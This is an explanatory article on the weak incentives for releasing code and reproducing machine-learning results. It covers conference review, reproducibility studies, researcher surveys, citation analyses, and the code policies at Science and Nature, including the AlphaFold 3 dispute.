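# Why open and reproducible machine-learning research goes unrewarded: incentives, funding and publication policies

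## How machine-learning papers are published, checked and credited

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most research papers in the field present a method and report how well it performed on some data compared with older methods. Because the whole experiment runs on a computer, anyone with the same code and data should be able to repeat it and get nearly the same numbers, which is harder to do in chemistry or psychology. But these attempts often fail because the code is missing, the data has changed, or the released program covers only part of what the paper describes. Authors would need time to release usable material, and other people would need time to check it, but a research career offers few rewards for either.

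### The route to print

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences and much less often in journals. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), held every December, is one of the largest conferences. Its procedure is fairly typical of the others.

Authors submit papers by a single yearly deadline. NeurIPS (2026) allows nine pages of main text and requires authors to remove their names from the paper and any code they submit, so that reviewers judge the work without knowing whose it is. Other researchers review the papers unpaid, and the authors can respond to the reviews. An area chair, a more senior volunteer in charge of a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and makes a recommendation. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the whole process, make the final decisions. The process is quick. NeurIPS (2026)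 scheduled reviewing for 29 May to 25 June and gave area chairs from 13 to 22 July for their first verdicts. The year before, the program chairs had made their decisions and published a retrospective by the end of September.

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions, of which the chairs accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs that year. There was therefore about one reviewer per submission, although every submission needs several reviews, and each area chair handled about eleven papers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, found that the number of papers at the leading AI conferences grew from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

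Nobody in the review process has to run a paper's code. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload their code for reviewers but doesn't require it, and it tells reviewers that they need not read the supplementary material, which is where the code would be. A reviewer with four weeks and several papers to review can judge whether an idea is new and whether the experiments look well designed, but mostly takes the reported results on trust. If anyone tests those results, it will usually be after publication.

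Journals take submissions all year round but handle far fewer papers than conferences do. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers from three journals in its 2026 meeting.

### Reproduction, replication and artifacts

Researchers can test a published result in two ways, and the terms for them have caused a lot of confusion. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society for computing, set its current definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). An independent team *reproduces* a result when it gets the same result using the authors' own artifacts, and *replicates* it when it gets the same result using artifacts it developed entirely by itself. In the ACM definition quoted by Beyer and Winter (2025), an artifact is a digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated. In machine learning, that means code, data, trained models and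 run logs.

In 2020 the ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduction" and "replication", on the advice of an American standards body, to match the usage of other sciences. Many older papers therefore use "replication" for what the ACM now calls "reproduction", and some authors, including Coakley and colleagues, don't distinguish between the two.

Reproduction and replication catch different faults. A reproduction can show that the authors' program produces the published number, but not that the program does what the paper describes, and a bug that made the original result look better will do so again. A replication tests the description, because someone has to build the method from it. It is also much more work, and when it fails, it's hard to know at first whether the paper was wrong or the replicator made a mistake.

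### What earns credit

Committees that decide on jobs, promotions and grants judge researchers largely by their accepted papers, the standing of the places that accepted them, and how often other people cite them. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, describe the resulting culture as "publish or perish", in which rating bodies grade computer-science conferences from A* down to C and researchers try to place as many papers as they can in the higher grades. They argue that this rewards apparent novelty over basic rigour. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, report that they find it increasingly difficult to publish a simple method, even one that beats every rival, because reviewers object that it lacks technical novelty. This is only their own experience, but if it's common, it pushes authors towards needless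 complexity, which makes replication harder.

A check of someone else's work does badly by all these standards. It offers no new method. If the original result holds up, the check confirms what most readers already believed, and they will go on citing the original. If it doesn't, the checker has to show that the fault wasn't in the check, possibly to a colleague who will later sit on a hiring committee. NeurIPS lets authors label a submission as a negative result but warns that the bar for such papers "is expected to be high". This kind of work also has no obvious venue. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers on scientific rigour in the field, found them scattered over subfields and specialised conferences, and urged the big conferences to open a track for them. Releasing the code for one's own paper is somewhat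 better rewarded, since papers with public code receive more citations on average.

Employers and funders could change researchers' incentives. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist in Trondheim, has worked on most of the measurements in this area. In his essay for the OECD, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, he suggests that universities give weight to transparent research when they hire. He also wants funding agencies to choose evaluators with a record of open work and to require grant holders to share code and data.

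### Three early measurements

How bad was the problem before conferences began to act on it? The first large survey came from Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*. They took 400 papers from two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, 100 from each of four meetings between 2013 and 2016, and kept the 325 that reported experiments. They didn't try to run anything. For each paper they ticked off a list of items in three groups (method, data and experiment) and averaged the share of items present in each group:

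score = (method + data + experiment) / 3

The mean score was 0.24, and no paper documented everything. Scores rose slightly, from 0.21 for papers from 2013 and 2014 to 0.27 for those from 2016. The scoring was stricter than it looks, because for several items the surveyors accepted only an explicit statement. A paper with a clear research question got no credit for it unless the text labelled it as the research question. The code counts don't have this weakness. Only 26 of the 325 papers (8%) came with code for the method, and 18 (about 6%) with code for the experiments. By 2024, the share of papers with open code at leading conferences had reached 69%, according to Coakley and colleagues.

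Documentation scores don't measure whether a result holds up, which someone has to test by trying to reproduce it. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports on 255 papers that Raff tried to implement himself between 2012 and 2017. He worked without the authors' code and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding. He called this "independent reproducibility", which is replication in ACM terms. An attempt succeeded if his own program confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims, with some leeway (a claimed 700-fold speed-up passed if he saw 300-fold). He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. Raff compares this with a "26% reproducibility" from Gundersen and Kjensmo, but their figure is the average share of method items that papers documented, not a rate of successful attempts.

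Raff wrote to authors about 50 of the papers he tried to reproduce. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't. His success rate on the 205 papers he didn't write about works out at 68%. The replies may have supplied details that the papers lacked, or authors who answer email may also write more careful papers. Raff himself suggests that a reply may have made him try harder. Gundersen and Kjensmo cite a similar but smaller difference in computer systems research, where Collberg and Proebsting could repeat 32.3% of 402 papers without contacting the authors and 48.3% after contacting them.

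Raff's 63.5% success rate may not apply to the field as a whole. He made all the attempts himself, many of them for a software library he was writing, and some of the algorithms were so well known that he could consult lecture notes. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, Raff calls the rate a lower bound because specialists might succeed where he failed. Gundersen and three co-authors later argued that it was probably too high, because replicating one method is practice for the next. Raff's success didn't vary significantly with the year of the first attempt, which counts somewhat against the practice argument, but his choice of papers still makes it hard to apply the rate to the field.

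In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because they couldn't get the data or hardware. They spent at most 40 hours on each of the other 22, writing their own code when they couldn't find the original, and never contacted the original authors. Seven of the 22 papers had public code and data, and fifteen had only public data.

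| Public material | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the team succeeded with six of the seven papers that had code (86%) and five of the fifteen that didn't (33%). The gap is large but the sample is tiny, and the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 49% to 97% for papers with code and 15% to 58% for those without. "Success" meant only that no experiment the team completed had contradicted the paper. The team ran out of time on most papers, and didn't complete the full set of experiments for any of the seven with code. A plausible reason for the gap is that twelve of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously, and code settles most such ambiguities.

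Raff had found no significant link between success in reproducing a paper and whether its authors had released their code. The two results are compatible because Raff never used the code. Authors who released code evidently didn't write clearer papers, but their code greatly helped the people who used it.

Both projects were published at leading conferences because of their statistics about the field. Gundersen's team ranked the papers in its study by their citations as of January 2018, but the study did not appear in the AAAI proceedings until April 2025. The longest of Raff's 255 attempts took four and a half years, on and off. He withheld the titles of the papers he had tried so as not to shame anyone, so a reader of one of the 93 papers he could not reproduce would not learn of the failure from his study.

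### Why shared code is not enough

Even with the original code, a rerun can give a different result, because training a model involves chance. A random-number generator sets the model's starting values and the order of the training data, and the generator's own starting number, called the seed, determines the whole sequence. Without the seed, a rerun produces a slightly different model and score. If the published score is the best of several runs, an honest rerun will tend to fall short. Results can also vary with hardware and software, because different chips and software libraries round arithmetic differently. Gundersen warns that such choices can reverse a conclusion. In the 22-paper test, though, the team reproduced, at least in part, all four papers that left out the seed, because it accepted different numbers that led to the same conclusion. The computing power required may be the bigger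 obstacle. Raff had access to computing clusters but never replicated a paper that needed one.

Five of the 22 papers came with code for the method but not for the experiments, and missing code stopped Gundersen and colleagues from finishing four studies. They nevertheless concluded that incomplete or badly documented code was good enough, as long as it was readable. They had far more trouble with data. For five papers, the dataset they found online didn't match the one in the paper, and for four, the authors hadn't explained how they split the data between training and testing. The team reproduced none of the papers with either problem.

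A paper is hardest to check when it disagrees with its code. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe authors who raise a benchmark score by combining several models, barely mention this in the paper, and leave the step out of the released code, so nobody else can reach the published score. They also describe code that trains on the test data when nothing in the paper indicates this. Rerunning that code may well reproduce the published score even though the score is wrong.

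## What authors gain and lose by releasing code: a survey and the citation record

Authors decide whether to publish the code behind a paper, unless a journal or conference has a rule about it. They have to tidy and explain the code, and most of the benefit goes to other people. In two surveys, researchers were asked how they make this decision. Other studies have counted citations to see whether authors who release code are cited more.

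### Why researchers share code and why they don't

Stodden (2010), in *The Scientific Method in Practice*, surveyed people who had registered for NIPS (now NeurIPS). The survey went only to people with American university email addresses, so that everyone worked under the same intellectual-property law. This excluded company researchers. Of the 593 people she could reach, 134 (23%) answered, and 42% of those were PhD students. They recalled their latest NIPS paper and rated about thirty factors on a seven-point scale, from a very strong influence to share to a very strong influence not to share. The percentages below give the proportion of respondents who said a factor influenced them in the stated direction.

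| Direction | Factor | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Encouraging scientific advancement | 91% | 82% |
| Share | Encouraging others to share too | 90% | 79% |
| Share | Being a good community member | 87% | 80% |
| Share | Publicity | 85% | 74% |
| Share | Improving the calibre of research | 84% | 74% |
| Share | Setting a standard for the field | 82% | 77% |
| Share | Encouraging others to work on the problem | 81% | 80% |
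| Withhold | Time to clean up and document | 78% | 56% |
| Withhold | Dealing with questions from users | 52% | 34% |
| Withhold | Possible use without citation | 45% | 44% |
| Withhold | Patents and other intellectual-property limits | 40% | not asked |
| Withhold | Legal barriers such as copyright | 34% | 41% |
| Withhold | Time to check privacy and similar concerns | not asked | 39% |
| Withhold | Advantage to competitors | 32% | 34% |
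| Withhold | Loss of future publications | 31% | 36% |

Drawing on the sociology of science, Stodden hypothesized that self-interest would explain both why researchers share and why they withhold. She concluded that it explained only withholding, which researchers do for private reasons such as saving time. They share for communal reasons, such as advancing science.

The questionnaire made the finding about withholding almost inevitable. All six factors she classed as purely communal were benefits such as improving the calibre of research, which are hardly reasons to withhold code, so the reasons for withholding had to come from the rest of the list. The finding about sharing rests on a narrow margin. Publicity, which she classed as private, came only six points behind the top reason for sharing code, and the ranking as a whole differed from a random order only at the 10% significance level.

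Stodden acknowledges that people also like to give noble reasons for what they do. In the survey, 81% said they had put some code online, but she found code on only 30% of their personal websites. Part of this gap exists because code is often kept on a laboratory's page or in a shared repository. People who care about openness were also probably more likely to respond. When asked whether they wanted a copy of the finished paper, 89% of those who answered said yes.

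The answers about drawbacks are easier to believe, because admitting to a lack of time does not flatter respondents. One wrote that cleaning up, documenting and supporting code "eclipses the other pros and cons". Stodden calls the burden of users' questions the "Newton effect", after Isaac Newton, whose first journal article brought him so many queries that he never published another. Respondents worried less about rivals than might be expected. About half of those who answered a question on the subject believed that someone had beaten them to at least one publication, but less than a third named the loss of future papers as a reason to keep code private.

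*Survey about Barriers and Solutions for Enhancing Computational Reproducibility in Scientific Research* (Gelsleichter, Banzi and colleagues, 2025, F1000Research) is more recent and covers all fields of research. The researchers recruited people through social media, blog posts and conference flyers in 2024, so nobody knows how many saw the invitation. Of the 133 people who completed the survey, 82% were in Europe. Their fields ranged from medicine to agriculture, so the results provide little evidence about machine learning in particular.

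Among the 113 respondents who answered the question about barriers to sharing code, 65% agreed that they lacked the time to write proper documentation, 51% blamed the pressure to publish, and 42% said they lacked funding to prepare the code. When asked about sharing data, 60% cited a lack of time, 44% a lack of funding, and 41% the sensitivity of the data. Only 68 of the 113 had shared any code in the previous five years.

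The two surveys offered different lists of reasons, so their percentages aren't comparable, but time ranked first in both. Pressure to publish is much the same complaint, because documenting code takes time away from the next paper. One respondent to Gelsleichter and colleagues wrote, "There are activities that are more highly valued that i do instead (publishing)." Another, apparently a PhD student, had to fight a supervisor who thought fully documenting the code's software requirements wasted the project's time.

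Of 74 people who had shared code and answered a question about why, 95% agreed that it was good research practice. Credit and citations were among the least popular reasons. Citations may matter little to these people, or they may care about citations but be reluctant to say so.

### The author's loss and the field's gain

An author can have good reason to withhold code that would be very useful to others. Suppose that preparing the code for release takes 40 hours. In return the author gets some extra citations and a tidier program, together worth 15 hours of work. Ten other teams use the code, and each saves 20 hours.

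author: 15 − 40 = −25 hours

field, including the author: 10 × 20 − 25 = +175 hours

The author loses 25 hours and the field gains 175, but nobody passes any of that gain back to the author.

Stodden compares code sharing to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone holds back. In the same invented example, if all eleven teams release code that the other ten can use, each team spends 25 hours releasing its own code, saves 200 hours by using the others' code, and ends up 175 hours ahead. A team that keeps its own code while the others release theirs ends up 200 hours ahead. But if every team keeps its code for this reason, none of them gains anything.

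This result depends heavily on how many people use the code. With two users, the field still saves a net 15 hours. With one user or none, the release takes more time than it saves, and authors can't know in advance how many users they will have. One of Stodden's respondents had written nearly a hundred carefully documented software tools and complained that colleagues kept writing buggy versions of the same functions. A respondent in the later survey knew how to package code properly but had never bothered because they doubted anyone else would use it.

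The 40 hours aren't fixed either, since Gundersen and colleagues found that code doesn't have to be tidy to be useful. An author who spent 5 hours on a rough release and got back the equivalent of 15 would gain 10 hours, though rough code may well bring more questions. Coding assistants should have reduced the time needed further since the two surveys, and Hicsonmez and colleagues expect them to at least package evaluation code. But the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, which suggests that a lack of time isn't the only obstacle.

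### Does reliable work get more citations?

A well-known finding from outside machine learning suggests that the people who cite papers don't value work that others can check. If they did, openness might bring enough citations to raise the author's return in the example from 15 hours to more than 40, and the problem would disappear.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined papers in psychology, economics and the social sciences that other teams had tried to replicate. Times Higher Education reported that the papers that failed to replicate received on average 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, and they kept this lead after the failure became public. According to UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, the gap came to 153 citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when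 a result is interesting. Interesting results also attract citations, which could explain why papers that fail to replicate are cited more.

A public failure to replicate does seem to reduce a paper's citations somewhat. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by an average of 14% after the failure was published. A paper with a large citation lead would keep most of it after a drop of that size.

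Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data from Serra-Garcia and Gneezy and came to a different conclusion. They had used a Poisson model, a common choice for counts, which assumes that the variance equals the mean. In their data the mean was 438 citations and the variance was 504,639. The standard deviation was therefore about 710 citations, whereas the model implies about 21. Underestimating the spread this much makes ordinary differences between papers look like strong evidence.

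The usual alternative is the negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter φ that lets the spread grow:

variance = μ + μ²/φ

where μ is the mean. Raff tried both models on three sets of data: the original Google Scholar counts, counts from another database called Semantic Scholar, and the Semantic Scholar counts with medical papers added. In none of the six combinations did the papers that failed to replicate have the advantage. With Google Scholar counts there was no significant difference, and with Semantic Scholar counts the replicable papers received more citations. But this wasn't an exact rerun of the original analysis. The data file had 139 entries, and Raff couldn't work out, even with the original authors' help, how they had arrived at 80.

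He also didn't trust his own six results, because even the best-fitting negative binomial version explained less than 1% of the variation. He blamed this on pooling fields and journals with very different citation levels. If a heavily cited journal happens to contain more failed papers, failed papers will seem to attract more citations in the pooled data, even if failing makes no difference within any one journal.

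Raff's own model is hierarchical, which means that it estimates a separate effect for each field but assumes that the effects resemble one another, so a field with few papers borrows some information from the rest. In simplified form, a paper's basic citation rate μ is

log μ = b + β × r

where b is the usual level for the paper's field, r is 1 if the paper replicated and 0 if it didn't, and β is the effect of replicating in that field. The model then follows each paper for up to ten years instead of looking only at its total. In year t the expected number of citations is

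μ(t) = μ × g^max(t − s, 0)

where g is a yearly growth factor and s is a delay before growth (or decline) sets in. Papers fall into a limited number of "citation styles", each with its own g and s, so the model can also show whether replicable papers gain citations at a different pace. A further term allows for years in which a paper gets no citations at all.

This model fitted much better, explaining between 19% and 41% of the variation depending on the data. It showed no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or the social sciences, but a positive one in medicine.

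Raff applied a similar model to the machine-learning papers he had tried to replicate himself. Those he could replicate received citations at a higher rate, and so did papers whose authors had released code. Rapid, "runaway success" growth in citations was also more common among the papers he replicated. The causation could partly run the other way, because famous methods are easier to replicate.

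Raff studies reproducibility for a living, but he found that full openness would cause too much trouble here. He was still keeping the titles of these papers secret, and he added noise to the published citation counts so that readers couldn't easily identify the papers. He had received many emails about the original project, some of them heated.

### Citations to papers with code

Two larger studies of machine learning compared papers with and without code. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, counted citations to papers published between 2016 and 2021 at NeurIPS and two other conferences, one on robotics and one on control engineering. At NeurIPS, the median paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without code in every year, and the gap was wider among older papers. For papers without code, the upper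 quartile (the count that a quarter of papers exceed) had nearly levelled off after four years, with increases below 20%, but for papers with code it was still rising by 79%.

Zhou and colleagues collected all the counts in August 2022, so these figures compare papers of different ages rather than following the same papers over time. Fewer authors released code when the older papers came out (28% at NeurIPS in 2016), and those who did may have been unusual in other ways. The search also missed some code. It found code for 69.7% of NeurIPS papers from 2019, while the organisers had counted 74.4%, so some papers in the group without code must have had it. Too few robotics and control papers came with code to conclude much from the counts for those conferences.

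The same team found that the most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2020 came with code, and that papers whose code had more stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub tended to have more citations. These findings are evidence about famous papers, but not much of a guide to what an ordinary author can expect.

Hicsonmez and colleagues later reported a larger gap. They used a language model to look for working repositories for about 55,000 papers from five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. Papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without. The comparison did not control for author or topic.

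*An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for such differences more thoroughly than the other studies, and found no significant difference in citations for papers that shared code, either overall or within any single field. It examined about 122,000 papers from 2018 to 2023, most of them from PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals. It adjusted for publication date, field, journal, the number of authors and references, and the authors' own citation records. Papers posted online as preprints before publication had 20.2% more citations, and papers with data in a public repository had 4.3% more.

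The estimate for code is imprecise because the model contains two overlapping variables, one for whether authors shared code and another for where they put it. But the two coefficients for code posted online add up to about −1%, so there is no sign that the imprecision hides a large benefit.

PLOS papers are mostly biomedical, and only about 6% of the sample dealt with computing. Colavizza and colleagues suggest that authors outside computer science may cite the code itself instead of the paper. Machine-learning researchers usually cite the paper, and they have a practical reason to choose papers with code. They need to compare each new method with older ones, which is much easier when they can run the older methods' code. Hicsonmez and colleagues know researchers who refuse to compare their work with any paper that lacks code.

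### Why the extra citations may not come from the code

None of these studies randomly assigned authors to release or withhold their code, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect citations. A large, well-funded team can spare someone to clean up the code and can also afford bigger experiments and more publicity. Careful researchers may write both better papers and tidier code. The subject matters too, since a mathematical paper may have no code to release and fewer potential readers. Colavizza and colleagues adjusted for authors' past citations, which removes part of this problem, but they point out that research quality and funding could still distort the result.

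Being cited can also lead authors to release code. In Stodden's survey, 67% of respondents said that the number of requests they received influenced them to share their code, and 71% said the same of a topic that was getting a lot of attention. When authors release code because their paper is already doing well, papers with code will have more citations a few years later, even if the code attracted none.

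A better test would follow the same paper before and after its code became public. Colavizza and colleagues mention one study that did this and found that monthly citations rose after the release. This design avoids comparing different authors, but the result could still be misleading if authors tend to release their code just as interest in a paper picks up.

In machine learning, some of the citation advantage of releasing code is probably real, because so many researchers need programs to run for their comparisons. The size of the effect is unknown, but a doubling is probably too high. Some of the gain must be citations that would otherwise go to papers without code, and that part would shrink if everyone released theirs.

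### Why many authors still hold back

Even if releasing code does earn more citations, they come late. Raff found that most citation styles began to make a difference only two years after publication. Researchers have to prepare the code at the start, when the next conference deadline is a few months away. A PhD student who publishes in the final year will be applying for jobs long before the extra citations arrive.

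That student often also wrote the code. Once they leave, nobody else in the group may understand it well enough to tidy it up, and the student has a new job to do. Hicsonmez and colleagues reject this excuse, and also that of having had no time to polish the code. They argue that tidying up is part of a developer's work, even for an intern who stays only a few months, and that messy code makes the results suspect. They may be right, but the supervisor has to set aside time for it, and often has no more reason to do so than the student. In Stodden's data, the odds that someone had posted code or data on their own website rose by about a third with each career step from master's student to full professor. She couldn't tell whether this came from experience, having more assistants, or something else.

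Competition from rivals is a smaller worry, but it deters some researchers from sharing code. A group that has spent a year building a program can get several papers out of it, and releasing it with the first paper lets others start on the second. In the survey by Gelsleichter and colleagues, 54% disagreed that they might lose publications by sharing code. Researchers seem to guard data more closely when it was hard to collect, and one of Stodden's respondents called such data a "bargaining token" that could get them a say in other people's experiments.

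Publishing code also makes mistakes easier to find. This puts an honest author's reputation at risk, and Zhou and colleagues list the fear of releasing faulty code among the obstacles. An author whose paper leaves out a trick that raised the score has a strong reason to release nothing or only part of the program.

Companies may withhold code because of legal restrictions, for security or to slow down competitors, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues, two of whom work at a company laboratory, Valeo.ai. A common compromise is to release the trained model and the code for running it, often under a restrictive licence, but to keep the training code. Outsiders can then check the model's score but can't see how the company trained it. Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that secrecy makes sense in a published paper, because if the paper contains enough detail for others to rebuild the method, the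 company gains only a little time, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. This is a fair scientific objection, but a little time may be all the company wants. The prospect of more citations wouldn't do much to persuade companies to release code either, since the researchers get the credit but their employer makes the decision.

Academics share these concerns. In Stodden's survey, 40% of the academics who responded named patents or other intellectual-property limits as a reason to withhold code. Publishing a program can make it harder to patent, because a patent office may then treat it as already known. Some fifteen years later, Semmelrock and colleagues still listed intellectual property among the main reasons for withholding machine-learning code.

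Gelsleichter and colleagues also asked what would help. Respondents chose up to five measures from a list and ranked them. Journals that ask for code and data came first, with 482 points out of a possible 600, ahead of rewards for researchers who make their work reproducible, with 439. The scores don't account for how many people chose each measure, so this order is only a rough guide. Still, it makes sense that busy people would prefer a rule to a reward that has to make up for the hours they lose, because under a rule their competitors must spend those hours too.

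## Journal rules: the code requirement at Science and two exceptions at Nature

In February 2011, Science introduced a rule that the code behind a paper "must also be available to any reader of Science", as quoted in the Cato Institute's *Reinforcing reproducibility*. But authors didn't have to post the code anywhere and could wait to share it until a reader asked.

### Emails to 180 authors

Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, tested what happened when someone did ask. They took a random sample of 204 computational papers that Science published in 2011 and 2012, after the rule came in. Only 24 (12%) came with code and data. In spring 2013 they emailed the other 180 papers' authors. Zimmer, in *How to Fix Science's Code Problem*, reports that the emails came from a Columbia University student and that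 the recipients didn't know they were part of a study. The replies therefore show how authors treated an ordinary reader.

Researchers sent material for 65 papers (36% of those contacted). *Replicability or reproducibility?* reports that another 26% never replied and that many of the rest were evasive. They asked why the student wanted the code, pointed to the paper's supplementary material, or promised to send something and didn't. Some refused outright. One admitted that the code was "not written with an eye towards distributing for other people to use".

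The team obtained material for 89 of the 204 papers (44%) and judged the results of 26% (about 53 papers) to be reproducible. The other 115 papers failed because the team had nothing to work with, and about 36 more failed although the authors had supplied something. Some of those 36 may have been sound, since according to Zimmer the team often couldn't run the code without further information from the authors or specialist knowledge it lacked.

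Stodden, Seiler and Ma concluded that the rule was better than none but not enough to make the research reproducible. It's not obvious that it was much better. In the same year, Collberg, Proebsting and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research*, emailed researchers to request the code for 260 computing papers, without citing any rule, and got it for 81 of them, or 31%. The two studies covered different fields, and Stodden's team wanted data as well as code, so the five-point difference doesn't mean much. Still, if the rule had made a big difference to how authors answered a stranger's email, the Science figure should have been well above 36%.

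### What Science changed in 2017

In 2017 Science began requiring authors to put their code in a permanent public repository. Authors now confirm on a checklist that they have done so, and an editor or copyeditor looks for the link. Valda Vinson, the journal's executive editor, told Zimmer that a few authors complained at first but that the journal no longer gets much resistance. She conceded that a busy editor might still fail to notice a missing file.

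This fixes the main fault of the old rule, because authors have to act before publication. But an editor who finds a link doesn't know whether the code works. Ana Trisovic, a reproducibility researcher at Harvard, and her colleagues ran about 9,000 code files in the statistical language R from a public repository, the Harvard Dataverse. Of these, 74% stopped with an error, and 56% still did after a program had fixed small faults. The files weren't specifically from Science papers, but Science's procedure wouldn't catch such errors.

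Someone who opens the code before acceptance can catch more errors. Zimmer describes how the bioinformatician Sofia Papadimitriou and her laboratory reviewed a paper for a journal whose editors encouraged reviewers to look at code. She couldn't download the code in the first round, but in the second she found an error that she believed changed the conclusions. The journal eventually rejected the paper. "If I didn't look at it, nobody would have noticed," she said. She acknowledged that this is a lot to ask of unpaid reviewers.

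### Google Health's breast-cancer paper

Nature leaves more to its editors than Science does. Its written policy requires authors to make code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", according to GGR Newsletter, a student publication that quoted it in March 2025. Editors decide which qualifications are undue, and they were lenient with two well-known machine-learning papers.

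The first exception appeared in January 2020. McKinney and colleagues at Google Health had trained a system to find cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays) and reported that it outperformed radiologists in some settings. They withheld the training code, saying it depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. They claimed the written methods were detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software.

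*Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020), a comment published in Nature that October, disputed this. The system combined three neural networks, and the comment included a table of the settings needed to train them. Of the 16 entries that applied, eight were missing from the original paper and one was unclear. For two of the three networks, the paper didn't give the learning rate, which controls how far a model adjusts at each training step. It also left out how the team had randomly altered the training images, a common technique that can considerably affect performance.

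The critics suggested ways around most of the obstacles. Google could publish the code even if outsiders could not run it as it stood, and add small artificial examples to show how to prepare the data. If the patient data had to stay private, Google could release the model's predictions alongside the correct answers so that others could at least redo the statistics. Failing that, it could let a few independent investigators inspect the data. The critics wrote that McKinney and colleagues, by sharing so little, had turned a scientific publication into the "promotion of a closed technology".

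McKinney and colleagues replied in the same issue. They thanked the critics for spotting the missing settings and published those settings in an addendum. They pointed out that any researcher could apply to use the larger of their two datasets, and that another group had already published results on it. The other dataset came from an American hospital system, and they weren't free to share it. They said that regulators would probably class the trained model as a medical device, that people might misuse it if it circulated without oversight, and that attackers might be able to extract patient information from it. They also said that medical technology had to remain commercially sustainable. Much of the code was already public because they had built on software Google had released earlier. They argued that the rest mostly moved data and coordinated Google's own computers, and was of "scant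 scientific value".

McKinney and colleagues had respectable reasons for withholding the patient data and the model, but their defence of withholding the code is much weaker. They had called their description sufficient, yet it omitted half the settings in the critics' table, so there was no reason to take their word that the unpublished code didn't matter. In their reply, they also claimed less than they had in the original paper, saying that skilled researchers should be able to "learn from and expand upon our approach", which falls short of getting the same result. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had submitted their comment on 1 February, so it took more than eight months to get a list of settings into print, and the exchange didn't lead to the code's release.

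### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 Nature published the paper on AlphaFold 3, a program from Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs. The program predicts the shapes of proteins and how they combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind had released the code of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, and other scientists had built many tools on it. This time readers got pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but can't be run on a computer, and a website where they could make ten predictions a day for non-commercial use.

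Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested to the journal in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. One of its ten authors, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The website didn't accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders couldn't test one of the paper's central claims. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and the website's limits would make it hard to tell whether the new program matched the original. Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but called this level of disclosure suitable for an announcement on a company website. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, and one academic group began rebuilding the program from the pseudocode.

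Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor in chief, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She described a long-standing policy of making code available "upon reasonable request" and said that the journal allows exceptions after weighing many factors, including biosecurity and ethics, and then looks for substitutes such as pseudocode. The policy she described is softer than Nature's written one and close to the rule that had failed at Science. The AlphaFold 3 paper didn't meet even this softer standard, since one of its reviewers requested the code and didn't receive it.

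Later that month, Nature gave a fuller defence in an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024). As quoted in *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the biochemistry society ASBMB, the editorial defended publishing research from private companies and upheld the editors' right to decide about code. This defence has some merit, because if Nature had rejected the paper, DeepMind could have kept the method secret, and nobody would have had any pseudocode. The ASBMB article replies that DeepMind could have posted a preprint or a blog post until it was ready to release the materials. Readers would have had the same information, but without the approval of a journal whose own reviewer hadn't seen the code.

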